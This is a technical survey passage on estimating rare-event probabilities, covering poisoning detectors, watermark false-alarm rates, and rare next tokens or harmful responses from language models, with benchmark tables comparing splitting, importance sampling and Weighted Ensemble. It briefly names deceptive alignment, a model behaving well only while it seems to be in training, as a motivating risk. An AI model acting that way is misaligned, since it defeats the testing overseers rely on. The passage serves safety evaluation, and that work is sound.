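A detector that screens training images for poisoning also needs a threshold. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. They tend to change less for poisoned images, because the trigger still makes the network favor the target class despite the noise. *RPP* takes the same measurement on a set of clean images, sets the threshold at a low quantile of those values, and flags any training image that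 falls below it.

This calibration needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of α takes at least 1/α − 1 clean images. That minimum is 19 images for a rate of 5%, about a million for 10⁻⁶, and about ten billion for 10⁻¹⁰.

Watermark detectors can need false-alarm rates this low. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that check billions of images on social networks or search engines for a hidden mark showing that AI generated them. A false alarm labels a real photograph as AI-generated. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a billion real photographs would produce about a thousand false alarms, while at 10⁻¹⁰ the chance of even one would be about 10%.

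Frédéric Cérou, Teddy Furon and Arnaud Guyader brought splitting to watermark detection for cases where this rate has no known formula. The input model describes content without the watermark, and the score is the detector's output. As in the DVD example, the threshold is the level that a last-particle run reaches after a fixed number of replacements. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ with 1,000 particles, this is the 23,015th level, and the safer upper end of the 95% interval is the 23,324th. At 40 moves per replacement, the run takes about 930,000 calls to the detector. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 430 billion samples to estimate the same probability as precisely.

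The algorithm needs only the detector's output, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simple correlation. Choosing the input model is harder, because nobody knows the probability distribution of real photographs. Guyader and colleagues avoided this problem in their watermark test by using random vectors as the content. For images, an analyst could use a generator that turns Gaussian noise into pictures, and refresh the particles by applying the Gaussian proposal to the noise. But every move would require generating a new picture, and the resulting threshold might not suit real photographs.

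The watermark test was also easy because of its symmetry. The detector accepts a strong correlation of either sign, so false alarms come from two separate regions on opposite sides of the space. The regions are mirror images, and the probability falls equally fast in both, so the estimate is still right even if all the particles end up in one. If the regions were unequal, a run could miss the more important one.

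### Watermarks with exact formulas

Some recent watermarks don't need splitting, because their designs make the false-alarm rate easy to calculate. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) proposes one for proving who owns a classifier. The owner picks a small set of training images and replaces their labels with ones derived from a secret key. After training, the owner shows that the network gives most of those images their new labels.

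A false alarm here means that an unrelated key matches just as well by chance. With c classes, a random key predicts each label correctly with probability 1/c, so the number of matches among s images follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ matches}) = \sum_{k=m}^{s}\binom{s}{k}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{s-k}.$$

In a test on handwritten digits, the network gave the owner's label for 33 of 40 images. With ten classes, the probability of matching at least 33 labels by chance is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷, which is quick to calculate.

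The formula accounts for chance matches but not for a thief who uses adversarial examples to create images that match a key made up after the theft. Kallas and Furon therefore derive the labels from all the images together with a cryptographic hash, so that changing one pixel in one image scrambles every label. The thief then has to keep trying until enough labels match by chance, which takes about 10²⁶ attempts in the digit example.

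The image watermarks that Gesny and colleagues study use geometry instead. A network turns each image into M numbers, which form a vector, and the detector measures the cosine of the angle between this vector and a secret direction. If the vectors of unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that the cosine exceeds a positive threshold t is

$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - I_{t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)\right),$$

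where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard software can compute. (The paper's rule for choosing the sign in this formula is the wrong way round.) With M = 20, doubling this probability to allow for either sign gives the 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ that Guyader and colleagues used to check splitting at a threshold of 0.95.

For a false-alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.76 for the Stable Signature watermark (M = 48) and about 0.38 for VideoSeal (M = 256). At this rate, the Stable Signature detector caught about 49% of images with the original watermark, averaged over untouched images and edits such as compression and cropping. The same detector caught 99% when Gesny and colleagues used it to guide the image generator.

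The formula is accurate only if all directions are equally likely. Stable Signature roughly meets this condition because it adjusts the network's output to remove correlations between the M numbers. If some common feature of photographs raised every cosine by 0.1, then with M = 256 and a threshold of 0.38, the actual false-alarm rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 20,000 times the intended rate. A test on 10,000 photographs would probably produce no false alarms, although it could still reveal the shift in the average cosine.

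Tree-Rings, another watermark, hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from. To check an image, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate that noise, then measures its distance from the secret pattern. Gesny and colleagues found that the original software calculated the false-alarm probability incorrectly, and they worked out corrections. They couldn't do the same for RoBIN, a related watermark with a high false-alarm rate and no theoretical guarantee, so they left it out of their comparison.

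Splitting could be useful for detectors like RoBIN's. The score would be minus the distance to the secret pattern, and splitting would not need a formula for how that distance varies. But it could take a lot of computation, because each new score may require running the generator backwards. For Tree-Rings, this takes 50 steps per image on Stable Diffusion 2 and four on two newer generators.

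## Rare next tokens: splitting inside a language model's activations

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a misread image is an unlikely next token. Wu and Hilton pose the problem this way. Draw a random prompt X from a specified distribution, run the model once, and see which token gets the highest logit. How often is it a chosen target token t? In symbols, the task is to estimate

$$p = P\big(z_t(X) > z_j(X)\ \text{for every } j \neq t\big).$$

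The prompts come from eight distributions and are 21 to 34 tokens long. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and another Python fragments that always end with a colon. Each token is drawn independently, so most prompts are gibberish, but their exact probabilities are easy to compute. The models are small transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

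Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. They chose this problem because they could measure the probabilities by brute force. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator then got only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under crude Monte Carlo.

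The larger aim is to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution of prompts wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability.

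### Why text makes splitting hard

Splitting has to change its copies in small steps, but the smallest possible change to a prompt is to replace one token, which may shift the logits a lot. Near the threshold, almost every replacement could drop the score below the current level. The algorithm would reject those replacements, and the copies would stay identical to their originals.

One way around this is to move a continuous vector and convert it into text before scoring, as Tit and colleagues did with images. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) represents each particle as 200 Gaussian numbers. A fixed random map turns these into 40 points in a small language model's token embedding space, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. The score is a property of the response, such as its length.

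With this method, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, produces at least 20,000 tokens for about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. The run took 3,700 model calls. In four settings where they also ran crude Monte Carlo, the average of five splitting runs fell inside the Monte Carlo confidence interval. But they don't claim the method is accurate for much rarer events, and their code doesn't correct for ties, which arise because many vectors produce the same prompt. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of small model, which affects the distribution of prompts. For one target model, changing the small model moved the estimate from 55% to 0.9%.

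### Searching for prompts or recombining activations

Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling and a different approach that extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Their first importance-sampling method, ITGIS, treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the target's logit on average, then samples the tokens with higher estimates more often. Their other method, MHIS, can also find combinations of tokens, for example when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. It replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to propose replacements, and favours prompts where the target's logit is high. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a delayed-acceptance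 version of MHIS.

If the search never finds a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes the SHA-256 cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability immediately.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability without finding such a prompt. It records the last activation for n random prompts and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts the pairs that would make the target the top choice. With n = 2¹⁶ there are 2³² pairs, which equals the number of prompts used to compute the reference values. QLD uses sorting to count the pairs without checking each one.

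QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if a is a standard normal variable and b = a² − 1, their correlation is zero even though a completely determines b.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, the two search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, both did better than QLD, which did better than fitting a normal distribution to the logit gap. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models, and MHIS did better on the larger ones.

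### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations themselves. Their method, GA-AMLS, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and store each final-layer activation, a list of 512 numbers, from just before the last normalisation step.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and transforming them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Without this step, a few coordinates would vary far more than the rest, and no single step size would suit them all.
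3. Approximate the whitened activations by a distribution in which each coordinate is independent and follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.
4. Take 2,000 stored activations as the starting particles. Score each by undoing the whitening, applying the model's last steps to get the logits, and subtracting the highest other logit from the target's logit. The threshold is 0.
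5. Run adaptive splitting with ρ = 0.4, so that each new level keeps the top 40% of the particles.
6. At each level, refresh every particle with 900 moves.

If u is a whitened activation and π is the fitted density, each Langevin move proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where h sets the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The usual Metropolis–Hastings step follows. For one coordinate, the gradient is

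$$\frac{d \log \pi}{du_j} = -\frac{6u_j}{5+u_j^2}.$$

This is the gradient of the fitted distribution, and it does not involve the target token or the model's logits. It pulls particles back towards typical activations, while the rising levels select the particles that come closer to producing the target.

A move doesn't require running the whole model, but each estimate needs many moves. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 40 million score calculations. On the two-layer model, an estimate typically took 408 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and 1.3 for QLD.

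For models this small, crude Monte Carlo is competitive with GA-AMLS. By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate on the two-layer model takes as much arithmetic as about 7.6 million full runs of the model. That many runs on random prompts would produce a token of probability 10⁻⁵ about 76 times, enough for a relative error of 11%, and would also count how often each of the other tokens appears. Running GA-AMLS for all 256 tokens takes nearly half the arithmetic of the 4.3 billion runs used to compute the reference values.

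Scoring activations instead of running the full model should save proportionally more arithmetic in larger models. In the two-layer model, a full run takes only about seven times as much arithmetic as scoring an activation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 128,000, the ratio would be about 500 for a 33-token prompt. Nobody has yet shown that the fitted distribution would be accurate enough at that size.

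### How to penalise a wrong estimate

Ordinary squared error is nearly useless for comparing these methods, because an estimate of 10⁻⁸ for a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a tiny squared error despite being a hundred times too low. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \log\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first pass every method's estimates through a fitted formula that turns zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting it requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer with a real rare-event problem wouldn't have.

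Parulekar and Liu instead change the loss, so that they can score the estimates as they are. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss for one token is

$$p^{\,r-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\delta)^{r}}\,dt.$$

The small number δ keeps the result finite at zero, and the exponent r sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high. With δ = 0, r = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and r = 1.5 treats errors in both directions equally. The formula then gives these penalties:

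| Estimate wrong by a factor of | r = 1.5, either direction | r = 2, too high | r = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

Suppose one method's estimates are 100 times too high on every token, while another's are exactly right on 99 tokens out of 100 but 100,000 times too low on the remaining one. With r = 1.5, their average losses are 16 and 6, so the second method ranks higher. With r = 2, the losses are 3.6 and about 1,000, so the first ranks higher.

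An estimate of zero gets about the same loss as an estimate of δ. For r = 2, Parulekar and Liu use δ = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, so estimating zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of about 3,000, and doing so for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ gives about 30 million. The scores of methods that often return zero therefore depend heavily on δ.

### The results and why the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark after fixing a bug in the public QLD code. The table gives losses averaged over the eight distributions.

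| Layers | r | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, GA-AMLS was clearly best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, QLD was best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this weighting penalises overestimation less than underestimation. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but a few of its estimates are far too low. The same reversal appears with losses other than the new one, as squared error on a logarithmic scale favours GA-AMLS and the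 Itakura–Saito loss favours QLD.

The searches did badly in both cases because they often returned zero. Their absolute scores depend on δ, but the main comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS held over most of the four powers of ten tested. Wu and Hilton ranked both searches ahead of QLD, but that ranking relied on the fitted formula that removed the zeros.

Even the best average in the upper half of the table, 17, is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. These averages are sensitive to the worst tokens. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD tie only because of the hexadecimal prompts. Without them, the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

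The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. At p = 10⁻⁹, 2³² prompts produce the token only about four times, so the reference has a relative standard error of 48%. This error is small compared with the estimators' errors. When Parulekar and Liu grouped tokens by how often they appeared in the reference sample, GA-AMLS had the lower loss with equal penalties in 13 of 15 groups. QLD had the lower loss for the most common tokens, those with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, on the two-layer and four-layer models.

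A developer who must not miss a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer QLD, and one who wants the most accurate estimate for a very rare token might prefer GA-AMLS. The case for QLD depends on its tendency to overestimate, which was observed on small models and is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

### When the fitted distribution is wrong

GA-AMLS starts from real activations, but from the first round of moves onwards its particles follow the fitted distribution. With perfect refreshing, a run therefore estimates

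$$P_{\text{real}}(S > L_1)\times P_{\text{fit}}(S > 0 \mid S > L_1).$$

The first factor is about 0.4. The second accounts for nearly all of the drop to 10⁻⁹, and its value depends on the tail of a formula fitted mostly to ordinary activations.

Repeating the run doesn't reveal this error. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 test cases. For GA-AMLS, the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%. The ideal variance formula gives 13% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the runs were about as consistent as one could expect. But the average errors for different tokens had standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000.

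Slow mixing doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The algorithm accepted close to its target of 57% of moves, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. In the runs examined, most of the correlation between a particle's current and earlier scores disappeared within 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 per level. These checks could still miss a separate region that the particles never reach.

A more direct test was to change the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu took 12 tokens from each of three prompt distributions on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal prompts, the results were:

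| Fitted distribution | Share at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom does so about once in 1,100. If the target requires unusually large activations, a Gaussian fit gives them almost no probability. The choice of distribution mattered much less for the other two kinds of prompt, English words and Python fragments ending in a colon.

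The assumption of independent coordinates may also matter, because real activations can be extreme in many coordinates at once, which is very unlikely under independence. A version with five degrees of freedom and a tail shared by all coordinates reduced the 8% to zero, but with 12 tokens, that is a change in only one estimate.

The fit can also make estimates too high. The Student-t density is positive everywhere, so GA-AMLS can give a positive probability to a token that no prompt in the distribution would produce. Its final particles can't serve as counterexamples either, because an activation may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining the estimates with tests on real prompts.

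An analyst can use the probability curve to partly check the estimate without running the model again. The 65,536 stored activations give the real fraction above any logit margin, with a relative error of about 12% where that fraction is 10⁻³. The analyst can then draw new activations from the fitted distribution and compare their curve with the one from the stored activations. A clear difference at 10⁻³ would be a reason to distrust the estimate at 10⁻⁹, but agreement would be little evidence that the fit holds over the next six powers of ten.

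*SCARCE* similarly measures an event that differs from the event of interest. In its jailbreak tests, it estimates the probability that the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, fall in a particular region. To correct for the difference, it multiplies this probability by the region's precision divided by its recall, both measured on labelled examples. This correction needs examples of the event, which are missing for a one-in-a-billion token.

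### Calculating the probability without samples

The distribution of activations can sometimes be calculated from the network's weights instead of fitted to data. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, while Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.)

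The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. The third-order cumulants measure skewness, and all cumulants from the third order upwards are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them in a simple, exact way. For nonlinear steps such as ReLUs, the algorithm approximates the change by expanding the function in a series of polynomials.

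Skewness matters for rare events because a small amount has a large effect in the tail. For a nearly Gaussian number with mean 0, variance 1 and skewness κ, the first correction is

$$P(Z > x) \approx 1-\Phi(x) + \frac{\kappa}{6}(x^2-1)\,\phi(x),$$

where φ is the standard normal density. At x = 3, a skewness of 0.1 raises the probability from 0.00135 to about 0.0019, an increase of 44%.

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a number computed near the end of a network 256 units wide would exceed 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples. The relative error stayed below 30% down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than 1/5,695. The method beat every alternative they tried down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and below that it did no better than guessing zero.

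They didn't compare the cumulant method with splitting, but the earlier formulas allow a rough comparison. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, an ideal last-particle run with 40 moves per replacement would need about 80,000 network calls for a 30% error, which is about 14 times as much arithmetic as the cumulant method uses. Splitting can estimate rarer events by using more particles and levels. The cumulant method has no random error to average away, so improving it requires a wider network or higher-order cumulants, which quickly take much more computation.

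The method's error also grows with depth. On networks with eight hidden layers, it did worse than crude Monte Carlo at estimating average outputs once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The larger obstacle is training, which gives the weights structure that the method's accuracy guarantees don't cover. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks would require information about how training produced the weights.

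They consider the problem worth pursuing because the estimate is differentiable, so training could lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event even if the event had never appeared in a sample. Wu and Hilton point out that minimising an importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them. In a first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

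## Splitting partly written responses of language models

Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS changes activations because prompts are hard to change in small steps. This difficulty doesn't arise when the prompt is fixed and only the sampling of the answer is random. A copy of a partly written answer doesn't need to be modified separately, because the model samples the remaining tokens at random and the copy soon differs from its original, as in Kahn and Harris's particle simulations.

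Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use this to estimate how often a model gives an unwanted answer to one prompt. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced Weighted Ensemble in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. For a language model it works as follows:

1. Start N empty responses to the prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
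2. Let the model extend every response by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial responses into groups.
4. Divide the N places for the next round among the groups, for example equally.
5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Give each place an equal share of the group's total weight.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the responses are complete, without regrouping at the end. The estimate is the total weight of the responses in which the event happened.

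Suppose there are four partial responses, a, b, c and d, each with weight 0.25. The first three look harmless and d looks ominous, so a, b and c form one group and d forms another. Each group gets two places. The harmless group has a total weight of 0.75, so two random picks from it carry 0.375 each. The other group has a weight of 0.25, so two copies of d carry 0.125 each, and the total weight is still 1.

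The model then extends all four responses. One copy of d turns harmless and the other stays ominous, so the harmless group has a total weight of 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.875. After the next round of copying, the harmless group has two responses of weight 0.4375 each, and the ominous group has two of weight 0.0625 each. If one of the two ominous responses ends in the event, the estimate is 0.0625. Crude Monte Carlo with four samples could only have given a multiple of 0.25.

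### Why the grouping can't bias the estimate

Write ψ(x) for the chance that a response beginning with x will end in the event. For the empty response, ψ is the probability p that we want. For a finished response it is 1 or 0. The proof follows the weighted total

$$\sum_i w_i\,\psi(x_i),$$

which starts at p and ends as the estimate. Extending a response changes its ψ, but the average over all possible next tokens equals the old value. Copying also leaves the total unchanged on average, because each member's expected weight after the draw equals its weight before. The expected value of the estimate is therefore p for any N and any grouping, provided that the grouping uses only what the model has written so far.

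In the example, let ψ be 0, 0.001 and 0.002 for a, b and c, and 0.1 for d. Before copying, the weighted total is 0.25 × 0.103 = 0.02575. After copying, the harmless group contributes 0.75 × 0.001 on average and the copies of d contribute 0.25 × 0.1, so the average total is still 0.02575. If we had grouped a with d and b with c, the average would have been the same, but we would have had a one-in-four chance of picking a twice and losing d.

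The variance that one round of copying adds is

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b,$$

where $W_b$ is the total weight of group b, $n_b$ is its number of places, and $V_b$ is the variance of ψ among its members. The sensible grouping adds a standard deviation of 0.0004 and the bad one adds 0.018, about 40 times as much. Good groups therefore contain responses with similar prospects. Small groups with good prospects also need more places than their weight alone would give them, since a rare opening has to be continued many times before its outcome is clear.

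The adaptive splitting of earlier sections drops the lowest-scoring particles at each level. Weighted Ensemble instead keeps the harmless groups, but represents them with fewer responses, each with a larger weight. It can still miss the unwanted answer if that answer depends on an opening that none of the N responses has, because later copying cannot produce that opening.

### Grouping half-written responses

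The ideal grouping would use ψ itself, but nobody can calculate ψ. It equals p before the first token, and after that it is a sum over every possible continuation.

The score that defines the event, such as a toxicity rating, works poorly as a substitute early in a response because it measures only what the text already contains. After ten words, a story that is about to turn nasty can have the same mild rating as one that will stay pleasant, so grouping by score at that stage puts together responses with very different probabilities of the event. The score becomes more useful once the behaviour has begun to appear in the text.

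Liu and colleagues therefore use the model's activations for the early rounds, because earlier research had found that these carry information about the safety of a response before it is finished. The algorithm groups partial responses by clustering their activations, then switches at a preset point to groups based on the score. Responses with similar activations need to have similar values of ψ, but the activations don't have to predict those values.

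This combined grouping needs no training, but it needs access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. An outsider could instead group by the score alone or by the output of a separate text-embedding model. Either choice keeps the estimate unbiased but may increase its variance.

### Changing the model instead

Weighted Ensemble always samples from the original model, while importance sampling for language models samples from a changed model and reweights the samples. Angell and colleagues make unsafe versions of the model by activation steering. They average a layer's activations over harmful examples, subtract the average over safe examples, and add a multiple of the difference during generation.

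A response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small mismatches between the steered and original models compound. Drawing each token from a mixture of the two models' distributions limits this, as does switching to the original model after the first few tokens. If the original model makes up half the mixture, each ratio is at most 2, and switching after 20 tokens limits the weight to 2²⁰, or about a million. Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, mixture and switching point using a tenth of the requests, then apply the same settings to all of them. On most requests, their estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with crude Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000. They also measured how often models flattered users or made things up, using about 5% of the samples that crude Monte Carlo needed.

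Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to splitting. (A different Zhao wrote *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*.) It trains a function to estimate how promising a partial response is. The method uses this function to raise the probability of promising tokens and to choose which partial responses to copy, and the weights correct for both. It in effect learns an approximation to ψ, whereas Weighted Ensemble only needs the partial responses to be grouped.

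### The toxic-story test

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The prompt describes a girl trying to open a mysterious old cabinet, and the event is a continuation that a toxicity classifier scores above a threshold. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,048,576 samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They then ran each method 40 times, with a budget of 14,336 samples per run.

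The efficiency gain in the table is the variance of crude Monte Carlo divided by the method's variance, for the same number of samples. The crude Monte Carlo row and the gains for the two importance-sampling methods were calculated for this report with the same formula.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
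| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Steered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The best grouping for Weighted Ensemble used the fourth layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens written so far, and switched to the score at the eighth checkpoint. Its gain of 2.16 over crude Monte Carlo is real but small. At this probability, a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples with this grouping and about 8 million with crude Monte Carlo. The other two methods, and Weighted Ensemble with the score alone, had more variance than crude Monte Carlo.

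The best grouping's average estimate is within 4% of the reference, but such close agreement is partly luck. The relative standard error is 28% for the reference, which comes from about 13 toxic stories, and about 25% for the average, which comes from 40 runs. The standard deviation of a single run's estimate is larger than the estimate itself, so most runs must have come out too low and a few far too high. Still, the best grouping almost always gave a positive estimate, whereas crude Monte Carlo would have given zero five times out of six.

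Grouping by the score alone produced the largest share of toxic stories. About 97% of its final responses met the threshold, compared with 77% for the best grouping, but its variance was nearly six times as high. Many of those stories probably descended from a few openings that scored high early on, while other paths to a toxic story were lost. The effective sample size did not reveal the difference in variance, since it was almost identical for the two groupings (751 and 752).

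### Larger models

The tests on larger models used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, along with its grader. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, from five runs of 1,024 samples each. The reference values come from 10,000 samples.

| Category of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered model | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Weighted Ensemble, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
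| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

The combined grouping came closest in every row, but these events are 200 to 3,000 times more common than the toxic story. With 1,024 samples, crude Monte Carlo has a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points in the first row, 0.60 in the second and 0.16 in the third, compared with 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 for the combined grouping. The combined grouping had a lower standard deviation only for the rarest of the three events, and five runs give only a rough comparison.

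This was also a poor test of the steered model. Steering is meant to make harmful responses more frequent, but only 2.3% of the steered model's responses in the first row were harmful, slightly below the original model's rate. Angell and colleagues got much better results with their own settings, so the steering may have been poorly tuned for this small budget.

### Changing the threshold after the run

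The strongest result for Weighted Ensemble comes from changing the toxicity threshold that defines the event. Liu and colleagues used a new story prompt, about an animal living in a big forest, and set up every method for a threshold of 5. They then used the same samples to estimate the probability at thresholds of 4.5, 4 and 3, where more stories count as toxic. The estimates are in units of 10⁻⁵, and the last column gives the error at threshold 3.

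| Method | γ = 5 | γ = 4.5 | γ = 4 | γ = 3 | Error at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.39 | 6.58 | 12.2 | 28.9 | |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.72 | 5.53 | 7.65 | 11.3 | 61% |
| Steered model | 4.53 | 5.25 | 7.79 | 12.1 | 58% |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.41 | 6.95 | 11.8 | 33.0 | 14% |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4, then score | 4.23 | 6.77 | 12.1 | 28.5 | 1% |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 2 with last layer, then score | 4.30 | 6.40 | 11.9 | 29.5 | 2% |
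| Weighted Ensemble, layer 1, then score | 3.76 | 6.63 | 12.4 | 28.5 | 1% |

All the methods did well at the original threshold, and the differences between them mean little because the reference comes from about 46 toxic stories and is uncertain by 15%. At threshold 3, the reference comes from about 303 toxic stories and is uncertain by 6%, which is far too little to explain errors of 60%.

The errors arise in stories scoring between 3 and 5, whose probability is the fourth column minus the first. The reference value is 24.5 × 10⁻⁵. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of 27% of this, the steered model gave 31%, and Weighted Ensemble with layer 4 gave 99%. The first two methods changed the model to produce stories scoring above 5, so they rarely produced lower-scoring ones. Most runs therefore miss the few heavily weighted responses that would make up the difference. Li and Xu's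 example with normally distributed numbers failed below its design threshold in much the same way.

Weighted Ensemble avoids this because its final weighted responses represent everything the original model might write. The estimated probability of any event is the total weight of the responses in which it occurs. One run therefore gives estimates for many thresholds, as in ordinary splitting, and also for events defined after the run. If a company adds a new kind of harm to its safety policy, it can search the saved responses for that harm and get an unbiased estimate of its probability.

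Here too, an unbiased estimate can be inaccurate. Lowering a toxicity threshold adds stories similar to those the groups already favoured. But a new kind of harm might come from openings that were treated as harmless, so that the run kept only a few copies of them, each with a large weight. The estimate could then vary more than one from crude Monte Carlo.

Users of importance sampling could have prepared for the change by designing for threshold 3 from the start or by drawing half their samples from the original model. The second option is safe but weak, because only about two of the 7,168 samples in half the toxic-story budget would score between 3 and 5.

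### Combining samples from several tilts

Dorman and colleagues take samples from several changed distributions at once. With the sign chosen so that a positive λ favours high scores, each has the form

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda S(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

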